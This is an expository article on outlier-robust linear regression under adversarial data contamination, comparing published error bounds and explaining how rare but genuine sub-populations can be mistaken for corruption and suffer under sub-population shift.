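# Error guarantees for outlier-robust linear regression, and whether they hold under sub-population shift

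## Linear regression, corrupted data and sub-populations

Linear regression predicts a number, such as the price of a house, from a weighted sum of other numbers, such as its floor area and age. A fitting method learns the weights from examples. The most common method, least squares, picks the weights that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors. It can go badly wrong when a few examples are false, such as a number with a misplaced decimal point, a reading from a faulty sensor or a record that somebody planted. Outlier-robust regression is the study of methods that still work in that case. Statisticians have worked on the problem since the 1960s. In 2018 several groups of computer scientists published algorithms that tolerate arbitrary changes to a small fraction of the examples and have a proven limit on their error. The algorithms' running time grows no faster than a fixed power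 of the size of the data.

A population often contains groups that follow different rules. When a group is rare in the training data, its correct examples can look much like errors, yet the group may be common where people later use the model.

### Least squares and the regression vector

Write x for the vector of d inputs, y for the label (the number to predict) and β for the regression vector, which lists the weights. The prediction is the weighted sum ⟨β, x⟩. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression*, start from the textbook model

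y = ⟨β, x⟩ + noise,

where the noise is random, independent of x, and has mean zero and standard deviation σ. An algorithm sees n examples and returns an estimate β̂. Klivans, Kothari and Meka (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression*, do without a true β. They score a linear function by its expected squared error over the clean distribution, E[(⟨β̂, x⟩ − y)²], and compare that score with the lowest one any linear function can reach, which they call opt.

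Under the textbook model the expected squared error has two parts. One is σ², the noise, which no estimate can remove. The other is the square of the prediction error ‖β̂ − β‖_Σ, where Σ is the covariance of the inputs: the d-by-d table that records how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. As Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026) point out in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples*, for inputs with mean zero

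‖β̂ − β‖_Σ² = (β̂ − β)ᵀ Σ (β̂ − β) = E[(⟨β̂, x⟩ − ⟨β, x⟩)²],

so this norm is the typical gap between the predictions of the estimate and those of the true vector. Suppose there are two uncorrelated inputs with variances 1 and 0.01. An estimate that is off by 1 in the first coefficient has a prediction error of 1. The same mistake in the second coefficient gives only 0.1, because the second input hardly varies. The average in the formula runs over the clean population as it stood at training, and a mistake that is cheap there can be expensive for people whose second input varies more.

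A single corrupted example can change a least-squares fit by any amount. Suppose five examples have inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and labels equal to the inputs. For a line through the origin, the least-squares slope is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², which is 10/10 = 1. If the last label changes from 2 to −8, the sum of the products drops from 10 to −10 and the slope becomes −1, although the other four points still lie on a line of slope 1. Each further unit of error in that label moves the slope by another 0.2. A corrupted input can also distort the fit. If the last example is (20, 0) instead of (2, 2), the slope falls to 6/406, or about 0.015, even though the label 0 is within the range of the other labels. Statisticians say that a point with an extreme input has leverage.

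Averages have the same weakness. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, take five measurements of a length, with mean 6.29, and misplace one decimal point so that 6.31 becomes 63.1. The mean rises to 17.65, while the median stays at 6.28. They measure this weakness by the breakdown value, the smallest proportion of observations that one must replace to move an estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean of n numbers it is 1/n, and the five-point example shows that least squares does no better.

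### What an adversary may change

Real data errors take too many forms to list, so theorists assume an adversary who makes the most harmful changes that the corruption rate ε allows. A guarantee against this adversary also covers any accidental errors at the same rate. Contamination models differ in what the adversary can see and change, as a sample of 1,000 clean examples with ε = 0.05 illustrates.

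Strong contamination gives the most freedom to the adversary, who can inspect all 1,000 examples, delete any 50 and replace them with 50 new points that have any inputs and labels. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart prove their results against this adversary, as do Klivans and colleagues. Deletion matters as much as insertion, because the adversary can remove every member of a group that has only 50 members in the clean sample.

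Huber contamination, which takes its name from the statistician Peter Huber, works by chance. Each example comes from the clean distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from some arbitrary distribution Q with probability ε, so the data follow the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ.

The adversary chooses Q but never sees the sample. About 50 of the 1,000 examples will be bad, give or take 7. The rest remain a fair sample of the clean population, since this adversary can add points but not remove good ones. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) classifies contamination models by whether the adversary sees the clean data and whether it adds points, removes them or does both. A guarantee against strong contamination also holds under Huber contamination, but not the other way round.

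The survey describes an intermediate case in which the adversary may shift the clean distribution by at most ε in total variation distance (the largest change in the probability of any event). The adversary can thus add and remove points, but without seeing the sample. *RobustLDS* (2026) describes another, in which the adversary chooses the positions of the bad examples before seeing the data and their contents afterwards.

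In the last model, the inputs stay correct but the adversary may falsify an ε fraction of the labels. Klivans and colleagues warn that much of the older literature uses "robust regression" to mean only this, and such a guarantee does not cover the false example (20, 0) above. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models of contamination. In one, every label has the same chance ε of being false, though the false value may depend on the input. In a stronger one, only the average rate is ε, so the adversary may concentrate the false labels on some inputs. With normally distributed inputs and a small fixed ε, the estimate can approach the true β as the data grow in the first of these models, at least with unlimited computing time, but not in the second. A 5% rate of false labels is thus more serious when the adversary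 can concentrate the false labels in one part of the population than when every label has the same 5% chance of being false.

### Corruption rate and observation noise

People use "noise" for both the corruption rate ε and the observation noise σ. The corruption rate is the share of examples that are corrupted, so it has no unit. The observation noise measures how far clean labels typically scatter around the line, in the same unit as the label. With σ = 0.1 and ε = 0, all the labels are slightly off, whereas with σ = 0 and ε = 0.05, 95% of the examples are exact and the other 5% could be anything. The symbol η is also ambiguous, because Klivans and colleagues use it for the corruption rate, while Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart use it for the random error in a clean label.

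Noise and corruption also respond differently to more data. In the five-point example, noise with σ = 0.1 makes the fitted slope vary by about 0.1/√10 ≈ 0.03. With 1,000 examples whose inputs have variance 1, that falls to about 0.003, because independent errors cancel, but an adversary's errors need not. Under Huber contamination at a fixed ε, as Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues note, no estimator converges to the true β, however large the sample. Error bounds for efficient algorithms contain both σ and ε, often as a product.

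### Groups inside the clean population

Two classic datasets show that an "outlier" can be either a recording error or a member of a real sub-population. The first records international telephone calls from Belgium between 1950 and 1973, but for six of the 24 years it gives total minutes instead of the number of calls. The second holds 47 stars of the cluster CYG OB1, with the logarithm of surface temperature as input and the logarithm of light intensity as label. Most of the stars lie on the main sequence, where brightness rises with temperature, but four giants are cool and very bright. *Statistical Inference for Gaussian Kernel Robust Regression with the gkrreg Package* (2026) treats both datasets by lowering the weight of points far from the fitted line. Rousseeuw and Hubert show that the four giants make the least-squares line slope downward, while a robust line follows the main sequence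 upward and stays far from the giants.

The six telephone figures are mistakes, and a good analysis should ignore them. The four giants, however, are what Rousseeuw and Hubert call correct observations of members of a different population. The robust line describes the main sequence well, so it suits an astronomer who wants to know about those stars, but it is useless for predicting the brightness of giants.

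A sub-population, or group, is a part of the clean population with its own distribution of inputs and labels. Its group weight p is its share of the clean training population. Sub-population shift means that these weights change between training and use while the distribution inside each group stays the same. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, give the example of a medical risk model trained at academic hospitals, where a minority makes up 10% of patients, and then used in a region where it makes up 30%. Every patient's record in this example is correct, and only the group weights change.

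Because only the weights change, the arithmetic is simple. The average risk, meaning the expected squared error over the whole clean population, is the sum of the group risks, each multiplied by its group weight. With two groups, if the minority's weight goes from p to q, the average risk changes by

(q − p) × (minority risk − majority risk).

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for any number of groups. The increase in overall risk depends on how far the group weights move, how much the group risks differ, and whether the weights move towards the higher-risk groups. If the model has equal risk on every group, the shift does not change its overall risk.

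The future group weights are often unknown, and the cautious measure is then the worst-group risk, the largest expected squared error in any single group. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that this equals the largest average risk under any choice of weights. The two are equal because a weighted average never exceeds its largest term and reaches it when all the weight is on the worst group. Some training methods target this quantity directly, including distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the loss on the worst distribution within a chosen set around the training distribution. The task is harder when the data do not record group membership, the case on which *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) concentrates.

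Among the datasets that Yang and colleagues assembled, the smallest group in Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs, has 56 of the 4,795 training images (1.2%), and the smallest group in CXRMultisite has 574 of the 338,134 chest X-rays (0.2%). These are classification tasks, not regressions, but they show how small groups can be in practice. An adversary with ε = 0.05 could delete either group entirely, because it can corrupt more than four times as many examples as the group contains.

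### The opposite-slope example

The full difficulty already appears with one input and two groups. The input x follows a standard normal distribution in both groups, and every example is valid. The label is y = x plus noise for 95% of the population and y = −x plus noise for the other 5%, with noise standard deviation σ = 0.1 in both groups.

With unlimited data, the least-squares slope is the average of xy divided by the average of x². The majority contributes 0.95 and the minority −0.05, and the average of x² is 1, so the slope is 0.90. A line with slope b misses the majority's true slope by 1 − b and the minority's by 1 + b, which gives

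majority risk = (1 − b)² + 0.01,
minority risk = (1 + b)² + 0.01.

At b = 0.90, the majority risk is 0.02 and the minority risk is 3.62. The average risk is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 3.62 = 0.20. No linear function has a lower average risk, so opt is also 0.20.

The line with slope 0 predicts 0 for everybody and has a risk of 1.01 on both groups. Its average risk is five times that of least squares, but its worst-group risk is the lowest of any line, because tilting the line either way helps one group and hurts the other. A more flexible model that uses only x would face the same trade-off, because x has the same distribution in both groups and so gives no information about which one an example belongs to.

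The least-squares line has an average risk of 0.02 + 3.60q when the minority has weight q, so its risk rises from 0.20 at the training data's 95/5 mix to 0.74 at an 80/20 mix. Once the minority passes 27.5%, predicting 0 for everybody has a lower average risk.

The training population in this example is 0.95 times one distribution plus 0.05 times another, which is exactly the form of Huber contamination with ε = 0.05 and the minority as Q. A minority group differs from contamination in whether anyone will need predictions for that 5%, which the formula doesn't show. In *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, a paper on predicting the time until an event, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) distinguish the two by writing the clean training distribution as a mixture of groups and then contaminating the mixture.

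An estimator with a proved error bound at ε = 0.05 stays accurate even if an adversary makes 5% of its training data as harmful as possible. The bound applies to accuracy on the clean population, with each sub-population weighted as it was in training. It therefore may not limit the error when a sub-population of genuine but unusual examples grows from 5% of the data to 20%, even though such examples look like a much milder test than adversarial corruption.

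## What the error bounds promise

There are two kinds of error bounds for robust regression. A recovery bound assumes the textbook model with a true β and limits the distance between the estimate β̂ and β. A best-fit bound assumes no true β and limits how far the average risk of β̂ can exceed opt, the lowest average risk of any linear function. The difference matters when a population contains several groups, as in the opposite-slope example, which has no single true β. A recovery bound can apply to that example only if the 5% minority counts as corruption, and then β is 1. Under a best-fit bound, both groups can count as clean data, and the target is the least-squares slope of 0.90.

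Theorists state upper and lower bounds up to a constant factor. O(ε) means at most a fixed multiple of ε, and Ω(ε) means at least a fixed multiple of ε. Most papers leave the multiple unspecified.

### Recovering a true β

Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart assume Gaussian inputs, Gaussian noise and strong contamination. If the algorithm knows the covariance Σ of the inputs, it can rescale them so that every input has variance 1 and no two are correlated. Their algorithm then returns, with high probability, an estimate with

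‖β̂ − β‖ = O(σ ε log(1/ε))

from about d/ε² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. After the rescaling, this distance equals the prediction error. The sample size reflects ordinary sampling error, which is about σ√(d/n) for n clean examples and falls to σε at n = d/ε². With 100 inputs and ε = 0.05, that makes 40,000 examples.

The algorithm uses the fact that, for the rescaled inputs, the average of yx is β, because E[(⟨β, x⟩ + noise)x] = β. Regression thus becomes the problem of estimating a mean, and a filter can discard examples that inflate the variance of yx. On its own, this gives too weak a bound, since yx varies with the size of β as well as with the noise. The error bound is O(√(σ² + ‖β‖²) ε log(1/ε)), which stays above zero even when the labels contain no noise. With ‖β‖ = 10 and σ = 0.1, it is a hundred times larger than the bound above.

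To remove the dependence on β, Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart work with the residuals of a least-squares fit β′, that is, with the differences between labels and fitted values. Their algorithm filters the residuals, the inputs and the products of the two, and refits until the data pass every test. Least squares always makes the average of residual times input exactly zero on the data it fits. Once the data pass, this average must also be close to its value on clean data, which is β − β′. It follows that

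‖β′ − β‖ = O(ε log(1/ε)) · √(σ² + ‖β′ − β‖²),

and for small ε this can hold only if ‖β′ − β‖ is O(σ ε log(1/ε)).

When the covariance is unknown, the algorithm first estimates it robustly from about d²/ε² further examples, which need no labels, and then proceeds as before. For 100 input variables and ε = 0.05, the number of examples needed rises from 40,000 to four million.

No method can guarantee an error much below σε, even with infinite data. For example, with a single standard normal input, σ = 0.1 and Huber contamination with ε = 0.05, true slopes of 1 and 1.016 give clean distributions that differ by about 0.05 in total variation distance. An adversary who adds 5% of bad points can therefore make the two contaminated distributions identical. An estimator then returns the same answer in both cases and is off by at least 0.008 in one of them. The difference in slope that an adversary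 can hide is proportional to σε, which gives the lower bound Ω(σε).

Under Huber contamination with known covariance, the best possible error is of order σ(√(d/n) + ε), and Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues report that efficient algorithms now reach it without an extra factor of log(1/ε). They also find that if every input is correct and each label has the same probability ε of being corrupted, the second term shrinks from ε to ε/√log(nε²/d + e), where e is the base of natural logarithms. With d = 100 input variables, n = 1,000,000 examples and ε = 0.05, the divisor is only about 1.8, and their lower bounds suggest that efficient algorithms cannot achieve this improvement.

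### Why an unknown covariance seems to cost d² examples

With unlimited computing time, about d/ε² examples are enough for error O(σε) even when the covariance is unknown. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart give evidence that efficient algorithms need about d² examples to get below an error of order √ε. Their evidence concerns statistical-query algorithms. Such an algorithm chooses a bounded function of one example, such as "1 if the third input exceeds 2, otherwise 0", and receives its population average to within some tolerance, without ever seeing individual examples. An average over n real examples is accurate to about 1/√n, so simulating a query with tolerance 1/d takes about d² examples. As of 2018, all the recent algorithms for robust estimation in high dimensions fit this description.

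The theorem covers Gaussian inputs with unknown covariance and noise variance at most 1. A statistical-query algorithm that always achieves an error well below √ε must either make a number of queries exponential in d or make a query that takes about d² examples to simulate. In the proof, the adversary hides the direction of β. Among clean examples with a given label, the inputs look like standard Gaussian noise in every direction except that of β, where their mean is shifted. The adversary adds points that restore the first three moments in that direction to their Gaussian values. Queries about these moments then give no information about the direction, and fourth moments in an unknown direction are hard to estimate. The adversary can do this by corrupting an ε fraction of the examples as long as ‖β‖ is of order √ε.

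The result is unconditional for statistical-query algorithms but does not cover every efficient algorithm. It also weakens quickly as ε falls, because the full bound divides d² by a factor that grows exponentially in 1/ε. If that factor were e^(1/ε), it would be about 500 million at ε = 0.05, and d² would exceed it only with more than 22,000 inputs. Adil and colleagues describe the bound as meaningful when ε is at least of order 1/log d.

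### Coming close to the best linear fit

Klivans and colleagues prove a best-fit bound. They assume labels between −M and M, and inputs that are hypercontractive, which limits how heavy their tails can be. The strength of the assumption depends on an even number k ≥ 4, the highest moment that it controls. Let r be the residual of the best linear function, so that E[r²] = opt. In the full statement of their theorem, the average risk of the estimate is at most

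(1 + O(C ε^(1−2/k))) · opt + O(C ε^(1−2/k)) · (E[r^k])^(2/k) + τ,

where C is the constant in the hypercontractivity assumption and τ is a tolerance that falls as the sample grows. The algorithm clips predictions to the range from −M to M. For k = 4, both powers of ε become √ε and the last moment becomes the square root of E[r⁴]. The informal version of the theorem at the start of the paper prints E[r⁴] without the root. That cannot be right, because opt is in squared units of the label and a fourth moment is in fourth powers, so a change from metres to centimetres would change the bound.

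If the labels are an exact linear function of the inputs, both opt and r are zero and only τ remains. Otherwise, a rare group that the best line fits badly can dominate the bound. In the opposite-slope example, opt is 0.20 but the square root of E[r⁴] is 1.40, and the 5% minority contributes more than 99.9% of E[r⁴]. The labels in that example are unbounded, but clipping them at a large M barely changes these numbers.

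The algorithm starts from the idea of running least squares on every subset that contains a 1 − ε share of the data and keeping the function with the smallest error on its own subset. One of these subsets contains only clean examples, so the smallest error cannot be much above opt. But the chosen subset may include false examples and leave out clean ones, so the function could fit it well and still be badly wrong on the clean examples it omits.

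Klivans and colleagues rule this out by comparing the clean data with the chosen data when the two differ in at most an ε share of points. The error on the clean data is at most the error on the chosen data plus the contribution of the missing points. For k = 4, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this contribution to √ε times the square root of the function's average fourth-power error. Hypercontractivity then ties fourth powers to squares, so a function cannot be extremely wrong on a few clean points without also being noticeably wrong on many. With the constants written out, the comparison reads

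clean error ≤ chosen error + 8C√ε · √E[r⁴] + 2C√ε · clean error.

Checking every subset is infeasible, because 1,000 examples have about 10^85 subsets of size 950. Klivans and colleagues rewrite the search as a problem about polynomials. Each example gets a weight w with w² = w, which forces w to be 0 or 1. The weights add up to (1 − ε)n, and the algorithm must keep every example with weight 1 but may replace the others with any points. The goal is to minimize the average squared error over the weights, the replacement points and the linear function. This problem is still NP-hard in general.

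The sum-of-squares method makes the problem tractable. A sum-of-squares proof establishes an inequality between polynomials by writing the difference as a sum of squares. For example, 2a² + 2b² − (a + b)² = (a − b)², so (a + b)² never exceeds 2a² + 2b². The algorithm looks for a pseudo-distribution over solutions rather than a single solution. A pseudo-distribution assigns an average to every polynomial in the unknowns up to a certain degree. These averages must respect the constraints and be non-negative for every square, as they would be for a real distribution, but no real distribution needs to produce them. For fixed k, semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization over matrices, can find the best pseudo-distribution in polynomial time.

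A pseudo-distribution satisfies every inequality that has a sum-of-squares proof of low enough degree. The comparison between clean and chosen data has such a proof if the moment bound on the inputs does, so the theorem requires certifiably hypercontractive inputs. The algorithm returns the pseudo-expectation of the regression vector, which is its average under the pseudo-distribution. Because squared error is convex, the error of this average is at most the pseudo-expectation of the error.

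In 2018 theorists could certify Gaussian inputs and several other families. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024) proved in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* that the required proofs exist for every subgaussian distribution, meaning one whose tails fall at least as fast as a Gaussian's in every direction. As a direct corollary, they derived robust regression for inputs that are subgaussian relative to their variance in each direction. Storozhenko (2026) proved in *On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions* that such proofs also exist for log-concave distributions, whose densities have a concave logarithm. These include the exponential and Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Both results extend the existing guarantees to more kinds of input without changing the dependence on ε.

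### Better exponents

Bakshi and Prasad (2020), in *Robust Linear Regression*, improved the exponents and showed that the new ones are the best possible. For certifiably hypercontractive inputs, their algorithm has a prediction error, measured from the best linear function, of

The error bound is O(ε^(1−1/k)) · √opt if the noise is independent of the inputs, and O(ε^(1−2/k)) · √opt if it can depend on them in any way.

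For k = 4 these are ε^(3/4) and √ε. The excess average risk is the square of the prediction error, so it is of order ε^(3/2) · opt or ε · opt. Klivans and colleagues have √ε in the excess risk at k = 4, which corresponds to a weaker ε^(1/4) in prediction error. When comparing the two papers, it is easy to mistake a squared error for an unsquared one.

For the algorithm, it is enough that large residuals do not tend to coincide with large inputs, which is a weaker condition than full independence. Bakshi and Prasad express it as a condition on the moments of the products of residuals and inputs. In the opposite-slope example, large residuals do coincide with large inputs, because the best line misses the minority by about 1.9 times the input. The average of x²r² is 0.58, almost three times the product of the averages of x² and r², which is 0.20. It is therefore safer to rely on the slower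 rate when a population mixes groups with different slopes.

Klivans and colleagues' argument that an excess risk of order √ε is optimal for k = 4, which would contradict the rate that Bakshi and Prasad prove, fails because its example lies outside the class of hypercontractive inputs. The example is an input that equals ±δ^(−1/4) with total probability δ, of the same order as ε, and is close to zero otherwise. Its fourth moment is about 1 and its second moment is about √δ, so the ratio of the fourth moment to the square of the second is about 1/δ. This ratio grows without limit as ε falls, so the input is not hypercontractive with any fixed C.

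Using higher moments brings the exponent closer to 1 but takes more computation. Bakshi and Prasad's algorithm needs about (d log d)^O(k) examples and runs in time n^O(k). For Gaussian inputs, they can let k grow like log(1/ε) and reach an error rate of ε log(1/ε), even when the noise depends on the inputs, but the running time is then no longer polynomial. Anderson, Bakshi and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time*, gave the first sum-of-squares algorithm with error O(σ ε log(1/ε)) in polynomial time, for Gaussian inputs with unknown covariance and independent noise. It needs about d²/ε² examples to reach that error. Their main aim was differential privacy, under which changing one person's record barely alters the distribution of the output.

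### Fewer examples and the condition number

If an efficient algorithm has far fewer than d² examples and does not know the covariance, the accuracy it must give up depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance of the inputs over all directions. Two uncorrelated inputs with variances 1 and 0.01 have κ = 100.

Fast algorithms usually improve an estimate in small steps, estimating the gradient of the average risk at each one. This gradient is proportional to Σ(β̂ − β), so a mistake in the coefficient of the input with variance 0.01 appears in it at a hundredth of its size. An adversary can distort the estimated gradient by about √ε times the full mistake. The distortion can be as large as κ√ε relative to the true gradient, as Adil and colleagues explain, so the steps are sure to converge only if ε is below about 1/κ². For κ = 100, that means one false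 example in 10,000. *Robust Regression Revisited* (2021) measures progress by prediction error instead, which relaxes the condition to ε below about 1/κ. Its error is O(σ√(κε)), but its analysis requires about d²/ε³ + d/ε⁴ examples.

In May 2026 Adil and colleagues showed that for Gaussian inputs the same algorithm needs only about d/ε⁴ examples. They did this with a sharper estimate of how often random Gaussian examples look irregular enough to mislead the filter. Their bound is smaller than d²/ε² only if d, the number of inputs, exceeds 1/ε², which is 400 at ε = 0.05 and 100 million at ε = 0.0001.

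For Gaussian inputs and independent noise, the main guarantees compare as follows, omitting constants throughout and logarithms in the sample sizes. The sample sizes for the two sum-of-squares results with k = 4 are the ones Adil and colleagues list for Gaussian inputs.

| Algorithm | Covariance | Examples | Prediction error | Limit on ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart | known | d/ε² | σε log(1/ε) | a constant |
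| Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart | unknown | d²/ε² | σε log(1/ε) | a constant |
| Anderson and colleagues | unknown | d²/ε² | σε log(1/ε) | a constant |
| Klivans and colleagues, k = 4 | unknown | d²/ε² | σε^(1/4) | a constant |
| Bakshi and Prasad, k = 4 | unknown | d²/ε² | σε^(3/4) | a constant |
| *Robust Regression Revisited* | unknown | d²/ε³ + d/ε⁴ | σ√(κε) | about 1/κ |
| Adil and colleagues | unknown | d/ε⁴ | σ√(κε) | about 1/κ |

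Adil and colleagues list an error bound of σ√ε for the algorithm of Klivans and colleagues. The theorem for that algorithm gives σε^(1/4) when k = 4, and the bound approaches σ√ε only as k grows.

The condition number affects only the last two rows. With about d² examples an algorithm can estimate the covariance robustly and rescale the inputs, which brings κ down to a constant. Adil and colleagues give evidence that the penalty is unavoidable with fewer examples. They extend the statistical-query bound to show that an error well below σ√(κε) again takes about d² examples. A separate result concerns what happens when εκ is large. It covers tests that compute a low-degree polynomial of the data, a class that includes many methods based on eigenvalues. Such tests cannot distinguish certain contaminated regression data from pure noise with fewer than about

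min(dε²κ², ε²d²)

examples. An efficient algorithm below this number might do no better, apart from a constant factor, than the estimate β̂ = 0, which ignores the data. If ε is a small constant and κ = d^0.01, the threshold is about d^1.02, so even mild differences in scale among the inputs would rule out a sample size proportional to d. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm that works with dε²κ² examples, and for κ up to √d the true requirement remains open.

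### The rates at realistic corruption levels

The order of the rates for very small ε can differ from their order at the corruption levels that people meet in practice. With every hidden constant set to 1 and the error in units of σ, the formulas give these values:

| Rate | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| ε^(1/4) | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| √ε | 0.22 | 0.010 |
| ε^(3/4) | 0.11 | 0.0010 |
| ε log(1/ε) | 0.15 | 0.00092 |
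| ε (lower bound) | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

At 5% corruption, ε^(3/4) is smaller than ε log(1/ε), although ε log(1/ε) is the better rate as ε approaches 0. It becomes the smaller of the two only when ε is below about 0.00018, and even at 0.0001 the difference is just 8%. Constant factors of 2 or 3 would outweigh these differences, so we cannot tell from the formulas alone which algorithm is more accurate at ε = 0.05.

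The constants in these bounds can be much larger than 1. Klivans and colleagues' comparison between clean and chosen data is one of the few places where they are explicit. For Gaussian inputs C = √3, and for Gaussian noise √E[r⁴] is √3σ². At ε = 0.05 the inequality limits the average risk to 28σ², whereas 1 + √ε would suggest 1.22σ². At ε = 0.0001 it gives 1.28σ² instead of 1.01σ². These figures are for the exhaustive search. The proof for the polynomial-time version also requires 100C√ε < 0.9, which for Gaussian inputs means ε below 0.000027, or 27 false examples in a million. Klivans and colleagues aimed for the right exponent and did not try to make the constants small, so the algorithm may work well far outside this range, but the proof does not cover those cases.

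### What the bounds leave out

The theorems share several unstated conditions. The clean examples must be drawn independently from one distribution. *RobustLDS* notes that theorists understand dependent data, such as measurements over time, much less well. Algorithms typically also need an upper limit on ε in advance. If the analyst sets the limit at 1% and the true ε is 3%, the guarantee does not apply.

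The most important omission is that no theorem above separately bounds the error for any group. Prediction error and average risk are averages over the whole population.

In the opposite-slope example, with both groups clean, opt = 0.20 and ε = 0.05, the bound of Bakshi and Prasad for arbitrary noise allows a prediction error of √ε · √opt = 0.10 if its constant is 1. The best slope is 0.90, so a slope of 1 is just within the limit. A slope of 1 fits only the majority, and an adversary can force this result by deleting all the minority's examples. Compared with the best slope, it raises the average risk by only 5%, from 0.20 to 0.21. The majority's risk falls from 0.02 to 0.01, as low as the noise allows, while the minority's rises from 3.62 to 4.01, about four times what it would be if the model predicted 0 for everybody.

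## Conditions on the clean data, and the rare groups they exclude

An adversary who may alter an ε fraction of the examples can delete any group that makes up at most that fraction. If only that group shows how some input affects the label, no estimator can recover the effect from the remaining data. Theorems about robust regression therefore assume that no small part of the clean population carries so much information. This assumption is usually hypercontractivity, and filtering algorithms rely on a related condition called stability.

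### Hypercontractivity

Pick any set of coefficients v and let z = ⟨x, v⟩ be the corresponding weighted sum of the inputs. The inputs are hypercontractive with constant C if, for every v,

E[z⁴] ≤ C² · (E[z²])².

The ratio E[z⁴]/(E[z²])² is large when z is usually close to zero but occasionally far from it. Its minimum is 1, reached when z is always +1 or −1. It is 1.8 when z is uniform on [−1, 1] and 3 when z is Gaussian with mean zero. Gaussian inputs with mean zero have C² = 3 in any number of dimensions, because every weighted sum of them is also Gaussian. Changing units does not affect C, since the condition already covers every weighted sum. Klivans and colleagues note that C does not depend on the condition number either.

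Hypercontractivity limits how much of the variation in the inputs any small group can hold. Let 1_A be 1 for members of a group A with weight p and 0 for everybody else. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E[1_A · z²] ≤ √p · √E[z⁴] ≤ C√p · E[z²].

With C² = 3, a 1% group can thus account for at most 17% of the total z² in any direction. Its average z² can be at most 17 times the population average, so its inputs can typically be up to about four times as large as everybody else's. A group with more extreme inputs requires a larger C.

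### Where the proof needs the condition

The best-fit bound of Klivans and colleagues depends on their comparison between clean and chosen data, the central lemma of their paper. The derivation below, for k = 4, shows where the lemma uses hypercontractivity. Let s be the residual of a linear function on clean data and r the residual of the best linear function, so that z = s − r is a weighted sum of the inputs.

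The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E[s²] ≤ chosen error + √ε · √E[s⁴].

The last term, which covers the clean points missing from the chosen data, can be very large if the function has large errors on a few of them.

Hypercontractivity rules that out. Write ‖s‖₄ for the fourth root of E[s⁴] and ‖s‖₂ for the square root of E[s²]. Since s = r + z, the triangle inequality gives ‖s‖₄ ≤ ‖r‖₄ + ‖z‖₄. The proof now uses the condition for the only time, to replace ‖z‖₄ by √C · ‖z‖₂. Because ‖z‖₂ is at most ‖r‖₂ + ‖s‖₂, and ‖r‖₂ is at most ‖r‖₄,

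‖s‖₄ ≤ (1 + √C) · ‖r‖₄ + √C · ‖s‖₂.

Squaring both sides and simplifying the constants gives √E[s⁴] ≤ 8C · √E[r⁴] + 2C · E[s²]. Substituting this into the first inequality and collecting the clean error E[s²] on the left leaves

(1 − 2C√ε) · E[s²] ≤ chosen error + 8C√ε · √E[r⁴].

If 2C√ε is 1 or more, the left side is not positive and the inequality says nothing. The lemma requires 2C√ε < 0.9, which means

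ε < 0.2025/C².

For mean-zero Gaussian inputs, the limit is 6.75%. If the labels are an exact linear function of the inputs, r is zero, and any function that fits the chosen examples perfectly also fits the whole clean population perfectly.

The lemma places no condition on the chosen examples, which may include false points with any inputs. Bakshi and Prasad get their better exponents from a comparison that requires both distributions to be hypercontractive, so their algorithm enforces hypercontractivity on the examples it selects. Their proof has the same weakness, because it divides by 1 minus a multiple of C√ε.

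### Stability

Filtering algorithms repeatedly estimate averages, such as the average of input times label, and stability is a condition on the points being averaged. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) informally defines a set of points as (ε, δ)-stable if removing any ε fraction of them changes the mean by at most δ and the variance in any direction by at most δ²/ε. If the clean points are stable and have variance at most 1 in every direction, an efficient algorithm can estimate their mean from corrupted data with an error of order δ.

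If 1,000 numbers follow a normal distribution with variance close to 1, removing the ten largest lowers their mean by about 0.027. If the set instead consists of 990 zeros and ten values of 10, its variance is also close to 1, but removing the ten large values lowers the mean by 0.1. Both sets are stable for ε = 0.01, but the second needs a δ almost four times as large.

Bounded variance gives stability with δ of order √ε if the analysis sets aside a few distant points. For variance at most 1 and d inputs, Li and colleagues use the points within 2√(d/ε) of the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most ε/4 of the clean population lies further out, and treating those points as outliers does not change the order of the error. With d = 100 and ε = 0.05, the cut-off is 89, while a typical Gaussian point lies about 10 from the mean, so this step discards a valid group only if it is very unusual.

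That loss is harmless when estimating a mean, but bounded variance is not enough for regression, as Bakshi and Prasad prove using one input variable and exact labels. The input is 0 for all but an ε fraction of the population, and for the rest it follows a Student's t-distribution with tails so heavy that the overall variance is about 2 however small ε is. The labels follow y = x in one version of the population and y = −x in the other. The two versions differ only in an ε fraction of the points, so an adversary can turn one into the other, and no estimator can tell whether the slope is 1 or −1. A robust mean only needs to be accurate on the scale of the overall spread, but a regression estimate must get the slope right in every direction in which the inputs vary, even if only a few examples vary in it.

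### A group that alone shows which input matters

Klivans and colleagues use a similar population to show that some condition on the inputs is necessary, even when the labels lie between −1 and 1 and are an exact linear function of the inputs. Without corruption, the error of least squares would approach zero as the sample grows, whatever the distribution of the inputs. They prove that, with corruption, no algorithm can guarantee an average risk below a fixed c > 0 on all such populations, however small ε is.

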